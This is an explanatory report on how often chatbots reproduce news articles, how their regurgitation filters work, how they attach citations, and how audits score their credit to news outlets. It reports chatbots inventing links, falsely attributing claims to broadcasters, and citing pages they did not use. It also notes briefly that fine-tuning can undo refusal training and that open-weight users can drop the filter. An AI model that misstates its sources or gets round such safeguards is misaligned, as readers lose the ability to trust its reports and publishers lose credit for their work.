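The rate in the first row is about 1,200 cases per billion conversations. A conversation can contain several answers, and OpenAI counts 95 million outputs in the same sample, so the rate per answer is closer to 250 per billion. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that over a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one conversation a week and the rate still applied, ChatGPT would copy a passage from these publishers about 1,200 times a week.

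The two longest passages were 29 and 43 words. Only the 43-word passage reaches the 37-word minimum, so some of the 24 cases may be coincidences. OpenAI's expert found somewhat longer passages, up to 122 words, from books in the same sample.

The publishers' experts report rates ranging from 20 cases per billion conversations for The Intercept to 1,100 for the Times and the Daily News group together. Much of the gap probably reflects the different sizes of the publishers' archives. The Intercept's rate equals one case in 50 million conversations, so it cannot come from the sample of 20 million alone. OpenAI's brief also refers to a pool of 108 million conversations, and two cases in that pool would give about that rate.

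Finding no copied text in 68,000 outputs rules out only frequent copying. If ChatGPT had copied text in one of every 23,000 answers, a far higher rate than the one in the logs, the test would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none.

The forced tests measure what the models can produce. An average of 2.3% could mean that ChatGPT reproduced about 18 words of each 800-word article, or nearly half of one article and nothing from the other eighteen. In the publishers' tests, under 2.6% of articles may still be a large number. The Times alone asserts rights in 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000. If the articles were of similar length, the last two percentages in the table would together amount to about 0.1% of the publishers' text.

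OpenAI objects that the publishers' experts used non-public models and settings that ChatGPT does not offer, and it accuses the Times of manipulating prompts. These objections are a good reason not to use the forced tests to estimate what users see, but they do little to rebut the claim that the models memorised some articles. OpenAI relies on the log figures for its fair use defence and argues that users could usually have told where a copied passage came from.

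### The dispute over the logs

The sample of 20 million covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It excludes business customers and software developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and it cannot be used to measure how newer models behave.

The publishers say the sample is not even a fair record of that period. In their July 2026 sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the chosen conversations because it had deleted some and failed to process others. They also say it deleted billions of other conversations, some after a court had ordered it to preserve them. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, which Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in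 January 2026, but the publishers say it still hides many of their names and web domains, which makes their articles harder to find.

The replacements alone are unlikely to change the overall finding. Even if the missing 2 million conversations had contained copied passages ten times as often as the rest, the overall rate would only have been about twice as high. The effect of the other deletions is harder to assess, because someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might have been more likely than other users to delete the chat.

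The publishers also wanted conversations from before OpenAI installed its regurgitation filter, because later logs contain only what the filter let through. MediaPost quotes their complaint that OpenAI added "Plaintiff-specific" blocks and filters after they sued. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million earlier logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. According to the publishers, OpenAI had assembled 78 million of these by June 2023 and stripped out personal details, yet it later told the court that it had no way to search large sets of logs. OpenAI had opposed the request, calling the logs incomplete and unrepresentative.

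Those 88 million logs and the 20 million sample make up the 108 million conversations in OpenAI's brief. In their opening reports, the experts on both sides identified 68 alleged cases of copying in these conversations, or about 630 per billion. This suggests that the early logs do not contain copying on a large scale, at least of a kind the experts' searches could detect. But OpenAI's brief gives no separate rate for the early period. The 88 million logs also contain no web searches, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT copied from live pages.

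The publishers made these criticisms before OpenAI published its figures. According to PayAuthors, the publishers argued in their October reply, among other things, that OpenAI had copied their articles whole. That argument does not depend on what ChatGPT displays. OpenAI repeated its count of 24 cases in a brief filed the same day, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

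The publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat "substantial and systematic" regurgitation as an established fact. PPC Land reports that in September they sought judgment over chatbot outputs against Microsoft only, because the sanctions motion against OpenAI was still pending.

### Filters and refusals

OpenAI tries to prevent regurgitation during training and afterwards. It removes duplicate passages from the training data and, since GPT-3, near-duplicates too. It also avoids showing a model the same excerpt again until the model has gone through the whole dataset. It then trains the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Finally, a filter checks the model's output as it appears.

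Comparing every answer with trillions of words would take too long, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that records whether a sequence is on a list without storing the sequence. The software converts each listed sequence into several positions in a long row of bits and sets those bits to 1. To check new text, it calculates the positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is definitely not on the list, and if all of them are 1, it probably is. With ten bits for each listed sequence, a well-designed filter wrongly flags about 1% of unlisted sequences.

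Such a filter can catch only the sequences on its list. OpenAI lists those that its own tests found prone to regurgitation, so a passage the tests missed can get through. Changing a word also changes the positions, so a lightly edited passage may pass if the stored sequences are long. Refusals work when the model recognises a request for copyrighted text, but a user might ask what happened to the city's lead tests and receive the Courier's sentence in reply.

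Neither measure removes memorised text from the weights. Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse, as the experiment with Times articles illustrates, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the filter. A filter against verbatim copying would miss a close paraphrase, as a search of the training data does. A filter strict enough to block close paraphrases would also block many ordinary statements of fact.

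### When a newsroom publishes a model's text

Suppose a Daily Ledger reporter asks a chatbot for a draft about the lead tests, and the draft contains the Courier's sentence. If the Ledger prints that sentence, it has copied the Courier too. US copyright law does not require the Courier to prove that the Ledger knew the sentence was copied, although a court may award lower damages against an innocent infringer. Newsroom codes do not excuse inadvertent copying either.

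The risk of copying is greatest where nobody checks the drafts. In their September 2026 brief, the publishers complain about what they call "pink slime", which is cheap material that its makers plagiarise or remix from real news outlets and present as local journalism. Their example is Prism News, which the brief describes, according to PPC Land, as running 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. PPC Land's account does not identify any article that Prism copied.

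The publishers also calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, or less than one cent each. Paying an editor $20 an hour to spend five minutes checking each article would add $1.67 per article, roughly 245 times the cost of generating it, so a business that depends on such cheap articles has little reason to pay for checks.

A newsroom could use software to help check its drafts against published news. The Times and the Daily News group used a similar method to decide which of their articles OpenAI and Microsoft had copied, looking for texts that shared at least 80% of their three-word sequences and one run of 16 words. A newsroom should drop the 80% requirement, which would miss a single copied paragraph in an otherwise original story. A search for any shared run of, say, ten words would flag the Courier's sentence, and an editor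 could then rewrite it or put it in quotation marks with credit.

A search for exact wording would not catch a paraphrase. To catch one, an editor has to ask where each important fact came from and open the source. If the reporter can name only the chatbot as the source, they need to find out who reported the fact first, then confirm it independently or credit that outlet.

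## How chatbots search the web and attach citations

A chatbot's software has the address of every page it fetches, but it can lose a source or swap it for another at each step between the question and the answer.

### From the question to the answer

In its September 2026 brief, OpenAI describes the steps that ChatGPT's browsing function, Browse, follows. Google and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, document much the same steps for their own search tools.

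The model first turns the user's question into a search query and adds context. In OpenAI's example, "when does MoMA open today" becomes "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026". The wording of the query can affect who gets credit. Suppose a user asks whether the water in the city's schools is safe. The Harbour Courier broke that story, but a user who has never heard of the paper will not name it, so the query will match the Daily Ledger's rewrite about as well. Local subjects may be especially difficult. According to testimony collected by the Justice Department, a Bing executive said that Microsoft's Copilot might not be able to write the best query about nearby restaurants if Bing had received too few local searches.

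The query then goes to a search engine, which OpenAI says is Microsoft's Bing. It returns links with short snippets of text. Bing's own crawler builds the index behind these results, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A rewrite or a syndicated copy may rank above the original. If the Courier blocks the crawler, its article may disappear from the results while the copies stay. Ranking matters most in the simplest mode described in Microsoft's *Web search*, which sends the user's question straight to the search tool and bases the answer on the top-ranked pages.

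Next, the model uses the snippets to choose which pages to open. OpenAI says more than 96% of the copies the publishers attribute to Browse were only snippets, and that it never requested the pages behind them. But a snippet can contain a story's main fact, such as that officials had withheld the lead tests. A model could take this fact from a snippet, then open and link to a different page.

Browse takes a limited excerpt from each page it opens, and the excerpt may omit the credit. If the Ledger acknowledges the Courier only in its last paragraph and the excerpt stops before that, the excerpt won't show who broke the story. More recent models can also search within a page, according to OpenAI's *Web search*.

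Finally, the model writes an answer from the excerpts and adds links. OpenAI says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear. This should reduce copying, but it doesn't ensure that sources get credit. The model may combine several pages in one sentence, taking the number of schools from one page and the number of months from another, and then link to only one of them.

### Pages that the model reads but does not link

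Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, measured how often this last step drops a source. For each of 13,929 answers that 11 models with web search gave in March and April 2025, they compared the pages in the search log with the pages the answer cited.

| Model family | Pages in the log (median) | Pages cited (median) | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
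| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Google's Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

GPT-4o looks best, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs list few pages other than those the model cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations were to pages missing from its log.

People using the Gemini app may have seen more links than the Gemini figure suggests. Strauss and colleagues used answers from the programming interface and counted only links in the text. In one format that Google documents, the links come separately from the text, and a developer has to insert them.

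The study treats every page in the log as relevant, but the model may have taken nothing from some of them, so an unlinked page is not always an uncredited source. Comparing pairs of models that answered the same question is more informative. Models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each additional page they visited. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the amount of credit depends more on design choices than on technical limits.

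### Three ways to attach a citation

In the first method, the model writes the citations as it goes. The software gives it numbered passages with an instruction to put a number after each statement, then turns the numbers into links. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that this is efficient because it takes a single pass, but relies on the model following the format precisely. The software can check that a number belongs to a page it retrieved, but the page may not support the sentence. Without that check, the number may not match any retrieved page. Strauss and colleagues had to discard some numbered citations from Gemini and Sonar because they led to no source.

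The second method adds citations after the model has written its answer. A second pass looks for a passage to support each statement. This is less common in research. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 18% of methods that use outside documents work this way, while 58% retrieve documents before the model writes. If the second pass leaves unsupported statements without a link, a link is some evidence of support, but it is only as reliable as the checker. The link cannot show where the model got a statement, because the second pass chooses it after the statement is written. Some versions try to trace the source by examining the model's internal signals, such as which words it was attending to.

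Tests of the second method, adding citations afterwards, have had conflicting results. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer from memory, then linked each statement to the closest passage they could find. The links fully supported only 26.7% of statements, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT saw the passages first and cited them as it wrote. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, favour adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses. On a fact-checking dataset, their most advanced method of citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but cited only 27% of the sources it should have. The equivalent method of citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and cited 74% of the sources it should have. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well the citations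 were added afterwards, since the simple version that Gao and colleagues used always linked to the closest passage, however poor the match.

In the third method, the system links claims to quoted passages from the source. *Citations*, Anthropic's feature for software developers, splits the supplied documents into sentences, and the model cites the sentences behind each claim. The software then copies the quotation from the document, so the model cannot invent it. Anthropic says these citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. It does not guarantee that every claim has a citation, and a genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it. But a reader can check a quoted sentence much faster than a whole article.

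The link data in OpenAI's *Web search* is less specific. It gives the page's address and title and marks the part of the answer the link belongs to, but it doesn't identify the sentence in the source.

None of the three methods guarantees that the linked outlet did the reporting, because an accurate quotation from the Ledger's rewrite would satisfy all of them.

### Citation recall and precision

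Two numbers summarise how well an answer's links support its statements:

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

The invented answer below has five statements and six links.

| Statement | Linked pages | Does the statement have full support? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials withheld lead test results for 14 schools. | Courier (supports it) | Yes |
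| They did so for 11 months. | Courier (supports it) | Yes |
| Lead can harm children's development. | Health agency (supports it) | Yes |
| The city has 60 public schools. | School district (supports it); tourist office (does not) | Yes |
| The mayor has dismissed the head of the water office. | Ledger, which reports only that the mayor is considering it (does not) | No |

Four of the five statements have full support, so recall is 0.8. Four of the six links support their statement, so precision is about 0.67.

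The usual automated version of these measures comes from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It replaces the human checker with a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. The function φ(C, s) equals 1 if the model judges that the cited passages C together imply the statement s, and 0 otherwise. A statement counts towards recall if it has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1.

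Precision is slightly more complicated because two pages may each supply half of a statement. ALCE counts a citation c as irrelevant only if c alone does not support the statement (φ(c, s) = 0) and the remaining citations support it without c. The tourist office's page meets both conditions, so it counts as irrelevant. If a statement gave the number of schools from one page and the cost of new pipes from another, both links would count as precise. All the links on an unsupported statement score zero.

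These measures don't detect whether a citation links to the original reporting or whether an answer copies its source. If the model replaced both links to the Courier with links to the Ledger's rewrite, recall and precision would stay at 0.8 and 0.67. Copying can raise the scores. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by repeating the top search result and citing it, and they use separate measures of fluency and correctness to catch this. A chatbot that reproduced the Courier's opening paragraphs with a link would therefore score very well on citations.

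### Recent scores

In 2023, even the best systems that Gao and colleagues tested gave incomplete support for about half of their answers to open-ended questions from Reddit. More recent systems write long reports from dozens of searches. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on this kind of work. At least 94% of the links from the 11 leading models worked, and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the pages supported only 39% of the cited claims for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with the other leading models in between. A reader who opens a link and sees the right subject may assume that the page supports the claim.

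When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models fail to keep each fact matched to the page it came from.

The test may understate how many claims had support. When several sentences came before a link, the software assumed that the link covered all of them, though it may have applied to only some. The automated judge of relevance also received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. If the judge of factual support had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down a long article.

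Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another it cites, based on real Perplexity queries, the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. The tests use different questions and standards of support, so their scores are not directly comparable. They also do not check whether the cited outlet did the original reporting, so their scores do not give error rates for news.

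### Did the model use the page it cites?

A page can support a statement without being where the model got it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the page supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also point to a page that the model retrieved and that influenced what it wrote.

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for when a model answers from memory and then finds a source to cite. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory, then link to a retrieved page that gives the same answer. The citation is correct because the page supports the answer, but unfaithful because the model didn't use the page to produce it, and the reader cannot tell. The model might even link to a page that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

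To test for it, they gave questions and Wikipedia passages to Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite sources. They then took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. If the model had relied on the original passage, this change should not have affected its citation. Yet it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage came from an unrelated topic, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

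Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

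After passages that the model had not previously cited were altered, it cited them for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used ordinary web pages. One of the Wikipedia sets came from the same collection of questions that Wallat and colleagues used, and its rate was 14%, far below the 57% they found. The two experiments used different models and different rules for choosing the phrase and counting the results, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

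Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents were no more faithful than the original model, and one was slightly less faithful. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. A company that wants faithful citations will probably have to reward them directly.

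Rewrites and syndicated copies of a news article share phrases with the original without anyone planting them, so a model that chooses links by matching words could easily link to the wrong article.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the citation is for. Someone checking a fact mainly needs a page that supports it, but paying publishers each time a chatbot used their work would require knowing which pages the model had relied on. A faithful citation can also fail to credit the original reporting. If the model read only the Ledger's rewrite, a link to the Ledger is correct and faithful, but the Courier gets no credit. A second pass that found the Courier's article would produce an unfaithful citation, but it would credit the newspaper that did the original reporting.

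### Being selected and being absorbed

Even a faithful citation does not show how much of the answer came from the page. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, April 2026) distinguishes selection, when a chatbot cites a page, from absorption, when the page contributes wording, facts or structure to the answer. Its framework is meant for website owners who want chatbots to feature their pages. It draws on 602 prompts, 21,143 citations and the 18,151 cited pages that could be downloaded.

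They estimate absorption with an influence score between 0 and 1:

Influence = 0.20 · min(r/3, 1) + 0.15 · (1 − f) + 0.20 · c + 0.25 · t + 0.20 · (b₂ + b₃)/2

Here r is the number of times the answer refers to the page, f is how far into the answer the first reference comes, and c is the share of the answer's paragraphs that the page covers. The term t measures similarity in vocabulary, with more weight on distinctive words, while b₂ and b₃ measure the overlap in two-word and three-word sequences.

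| Platform | Citations per prompt | Share of citations to news | Mean influence | Median influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 31% | 0.271 | 0.261 |
| Google | 12.1 | 19% | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 16% | 0.065 | 0.033 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages but appeared to use each one more. News made up a larger share of its citations, although all three platforms cited about two or three news pages per prompt.

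Zhang and colleagues say the gap in influence may partly reflect how each product displays its citations or how their software read the answers. A single reference adds at least 0.067 to a page's score, and the medians for Google and Perplexity are below that, so more than half of their cited pages must have had no reference that the software could find in the answer's text.

Chatbots often selected news pages but seemed to use relatively little of their content. News pages had an average influence score of 0.073, compared with 0.214 for encyclopedias. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots use news to identify timely sources and then rely on other pages for explanation. However, news made up under 9% of the pages with a score, even though it received 16% to 31% of citations, presumably because many news pages failed to download or were put in another category.

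The score is also poorly suited to exclusives. If a chatbot reworded one fact from the Courier and cited the paper once near the end of a long answer, the Courier's influence would be low, even if nobody else had known the fact. Pages in the top quarter for influence averaged 1,943 words, compared with 170 in the bottom quarter, and pages with definitions or comparisons also scored higher. If a company paid publishers by this score, the Courier would probably earn more from a long explainer about lead pipes than from the investigation that uncovered the hidden tests. It would earn nothing when a chatbot used its reporting without citing it, because the score covers only cited pages.

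## How often chatbots credit the right news source

The citation tests described so far mostly used general questions, but several audits since early 2025 have focused on news. They suggest that chatbots have become fairly accurate about current events but still don't reliably credit the reporting. The audits define failure differently, so their percentages can't be combined into a single error rate.

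### Questions about the day's news

For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues spent two weeks in February 2026 collecting each day's articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or the exact words of a quotation. Six models answered every question with web search on and an instruction to cite their sources, and software marked the answers.

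| Model | Answers with at least one link | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The first column counts any link, whether or not the page supports the answer. The models that cited most often were not reliably the most accurate. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31 (p = 0.54), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. With only six models, though, the correlation would have needed to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real connection.

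Every question came from a BBC article, but most of the models whose links could be traced rarely cited the BBC. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none. The Gemini models' sources are harder to count because they often gave redirect links that hide the destination. The BBC tries to keep AI crawlers out, so companies that respect its wishes have less chance to cite it. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's higher rate may reflect looser crawling rather than better searching.

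A model that didn't link to the BBC may still have credited the original source, since the BBC's article may have relied on a news agency or a local paper. The researchers accepted a correct answer from any source, and the study doesn't distinguish between models that cited the original report and models that cited a rewrite.

Most of the models' errors came from the search. In 39% of the 1,497 errors, the model found nothing useful, and in another 33% it found a page on the same subject that gave different details. Readers would find the second kind hard to catch, because the linked page would seem to confirm the wrong answer.

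All six models did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, though with only 3.1% of the citations. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered 10–12%, the figure in English-language maritime reports. Part of the gap arises because BBC Hindi carries more local stories, on which the models do worse in any language. Sending every question from servers in the United States may also have tilted the search results towards English.

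The accuracy figures are probably higher than users would see. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test without the multiple-choice options, and average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

### Journalists' ratings of the sources

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used human graders instead. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in May and June 2025. One question was "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote them.

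They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and significant sourcing problems in 31%. The sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support, claims about sources that nobody could verify, and answers with no direct link. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems would fall to 18%.

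Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to it. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC. Evaluators noted false or unverifiable attributions like this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Such attributions seem worse for an outlet than no credit, because readers may blame it for mistakes it didn't make.

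Each question began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have encouraged these claims. The EBU thinks Gemini may have said it was following this request without doing so. The 54% figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary questions.

ChatGPT and Copilot invented links, including some to the broadcasters' own sites. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no coverage of a subject on which it had published articles. The American broadcaster NPR complained that Perplexity had not put quotation marks around direct quotes, which NPR said "can be considered plagiarism".

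The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result. Hiding the assistants' names would have prevented favouritism between products, but not a general strictness towards AI. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% to 51% across broadcasters, probably in part because some newsrooms marked more strictly than others. However, broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers allowed them for the test, so the assistants had better access to the material than usual.

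### Identifying an article from an excerpt

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran the most direct test of whether chatbots credit the right news source, published in March 2025 in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers, gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Because they supplied the article's exact words, they knew which article each tool should have named.

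The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some of these answers credited the right outlet, because the researchers also marked down answers that identified the article but gave a bad link. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers.

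Some wrong links led to republished copies of articles. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, and ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler.

Few people ask a chatbot to identify a quotation, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often users see a wrong credit. The researchers ran each query only once, and the tools might have answered differently on a second attempt. They also used only excerpts for which Google returned the original in its first three results, which shows that the task was possible but rules out a fair comparison with Google.

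### Credit in answers from memory

Bridgman and Owen's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. Of the answers about events from the models' training period, 74% showed at least partial knowledge of the story, and 92% of the answers that did so named no source. The policy brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy gives a figure of 82% for all answers about such events. The difference may come from answers that showed little knowledge of the story but referred the user to a news outlet.

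These results fit Naser's finding that models rarely give references unless asked, but the results do not show which outlet a model learned a story from.

In a second test, the McGill researchers turned web search on and asked about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. The chatbots gave links more readily but often left the outlet's name out of the text. The researchers write, in a passage quoted in HANA News' *MediaMorph Edition 95*, that people reading the answer itself "rarely see an indication of whose journalism they are consuming". Many of these answers would pass an audit that counts links but would not meet the Associated Press's requirement that its own staff name the source in the story.

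### AI-generated pages as sources

Chatbots also cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, which classifies text as human- or machine-written. It flagged about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, with the highest share in answers about the environment.

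Pangram's mistakes probably do not explain the result. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred human-written pages as AI-generated, those errors would account for less than one percentage point of the 16%. The figure is harder to interpret because it counts each page once, however often the chatbots cited it, and the questions were about general knowledge, not breaking news. An AI-generated page can also be accurate, or come from a newspaper. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated.

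Like the Daily Ledger's rewrite, such a page can displace the Harbour Courier's story by ranking above it in a search or by staying available when the Courier blocks a crawler. A website can also have a model write the page to match what parents are likely to type, with a headline such as "Is the water safe in our city's schools?" If other sites then rewrite that page, a reader who checks several links will find the same claims in all of them. Any error in the first rewrite may spread to the others, and a correction in the Courier may never reach any of them.

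Blocking could make this more common. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers more often than sites carrying misinformation do. A page also does not seem to need much of a reputation to be cited. In controlled experiments, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that AI search tools could cite material placed on publishing platforms they favour and include it in their answers. Many of those platforms accept posts from anyone with an ordinary account.

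*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the AI summaries above Google's search results cited sites that were, on the whole, more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. But a credible site can still publish a rewrite of another outlet's reporting, and four of the five most cited sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram, which mostly carry or summarise other people's work.

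None of these studies traced the pages back to the articles they drew on, so nobody knows how often chatbots credit AI-generated rewrites instead of the original news reports.

### Does a citation make an answer more reliable?

A link is weak evidence that an answer is right. The EBU's results support this, as does the weak correlation that Suzgun and colleagues found. The four assistants' rates of significant sourcing problems ranged from 15% to 72%, but their rates of significant inaccuracy were all between 18% and 22%. Gemini's sourcing was far worse than the others', but its answers were about as accurate.

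Chatbots answer much more accurately when they can search the web. On the US & Canada questions, models in the study by Suzgun and colleagues answered 51–61% correctly with search off and 89–97% with it on. A link can therefore be a good sign if it shows that the model looked something up, but it is weaker evidence that the model found the right page, and extra links may add nothing. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the answer listed nine links but used only three, and the unused ones included an article about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

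These comparisons are between different products. A better test would compare cited and uncited answers that the same model gave to questions of similar difficulty, but none of the audits reports such a test.

A link lets readers check an answer, but journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single one could take hours.

### Do licensed publishers get better credit?

A licence may help an outlet get cited, but there is little evidence that it makes citations more accurate. In the Tow Center's test, Time magazine, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, also had a deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT correctly identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro linked to copies of Texas Tribune articles even though the Tribune was a Perplexity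 partner. The test used only ten excerpts per publisher, so chance could explain quite large differences between publishers. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told Columbia Journalism Review that the intention was to display content accurately, but that the AI companies had not promised perfect accuracy.

Licences may have more effect on which outlets appear at all. In a study published in January 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, examined the news sources in answers from four AI tools. *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed* reports that the Guardian, which has a licence with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and the BBC in none. The Telegraph appeared in 4%, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. OpenAI replied that it respected the choice of publishers such as the BBC not to have their content in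 ChatGPT's answers.

Figures from other tools make the role of licences harder to judge. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that the Guardian was also Gemini's most common source, in 53% of answers, so its popularity with ChatGPT may be partly because its articles are free to read. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of news queries. Perplexity used it for 36%, even though the BBC blocks its crawlers, as *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) points out. Unlicensed outlets can evidently be cited often if a tool can access their work.

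The IPPR figures also measure how often an outlet appears, not whether it deserved the credit. An audit could isolate the effect of a licence on credit by comparing how often chatbots credited a publisher before and after it signed a deal, using stories the publisher had reported first.

### Have error rates fallen?

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which took part in two rounds of testing. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 and in 37% of 237 answers from May and June 2025. Sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity but stayed at about 47% for Gemini.

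The overall drop is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the two rounds differed somewhat. The BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. Organisers also had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so these probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which are especially hard for assistants. Better assistants and easier questions could both have contributed to the drop.

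Answers to questions about fresh news have clearly become more accurate. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems scored roughly 60% on an earlier benchmark, RealTimeQA, in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, compared with about 95% in their own test. The questions were different, but probably not different enough to explain the whole rise. None of those scores measures credit, however, and the audits that come closer to measuring it cannot be lined up by date to show a trend:

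| Audit | When tested | What counted against the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | February 2025 | Naming the wrong article or publisher, or giving a wrong link, for a supplied excerpt |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Links that did not support the claims, unverifiable claims about sources, or no direct link |
| Bridgman and Owen | February–March 2026 | Naming no source in an answer from memory |

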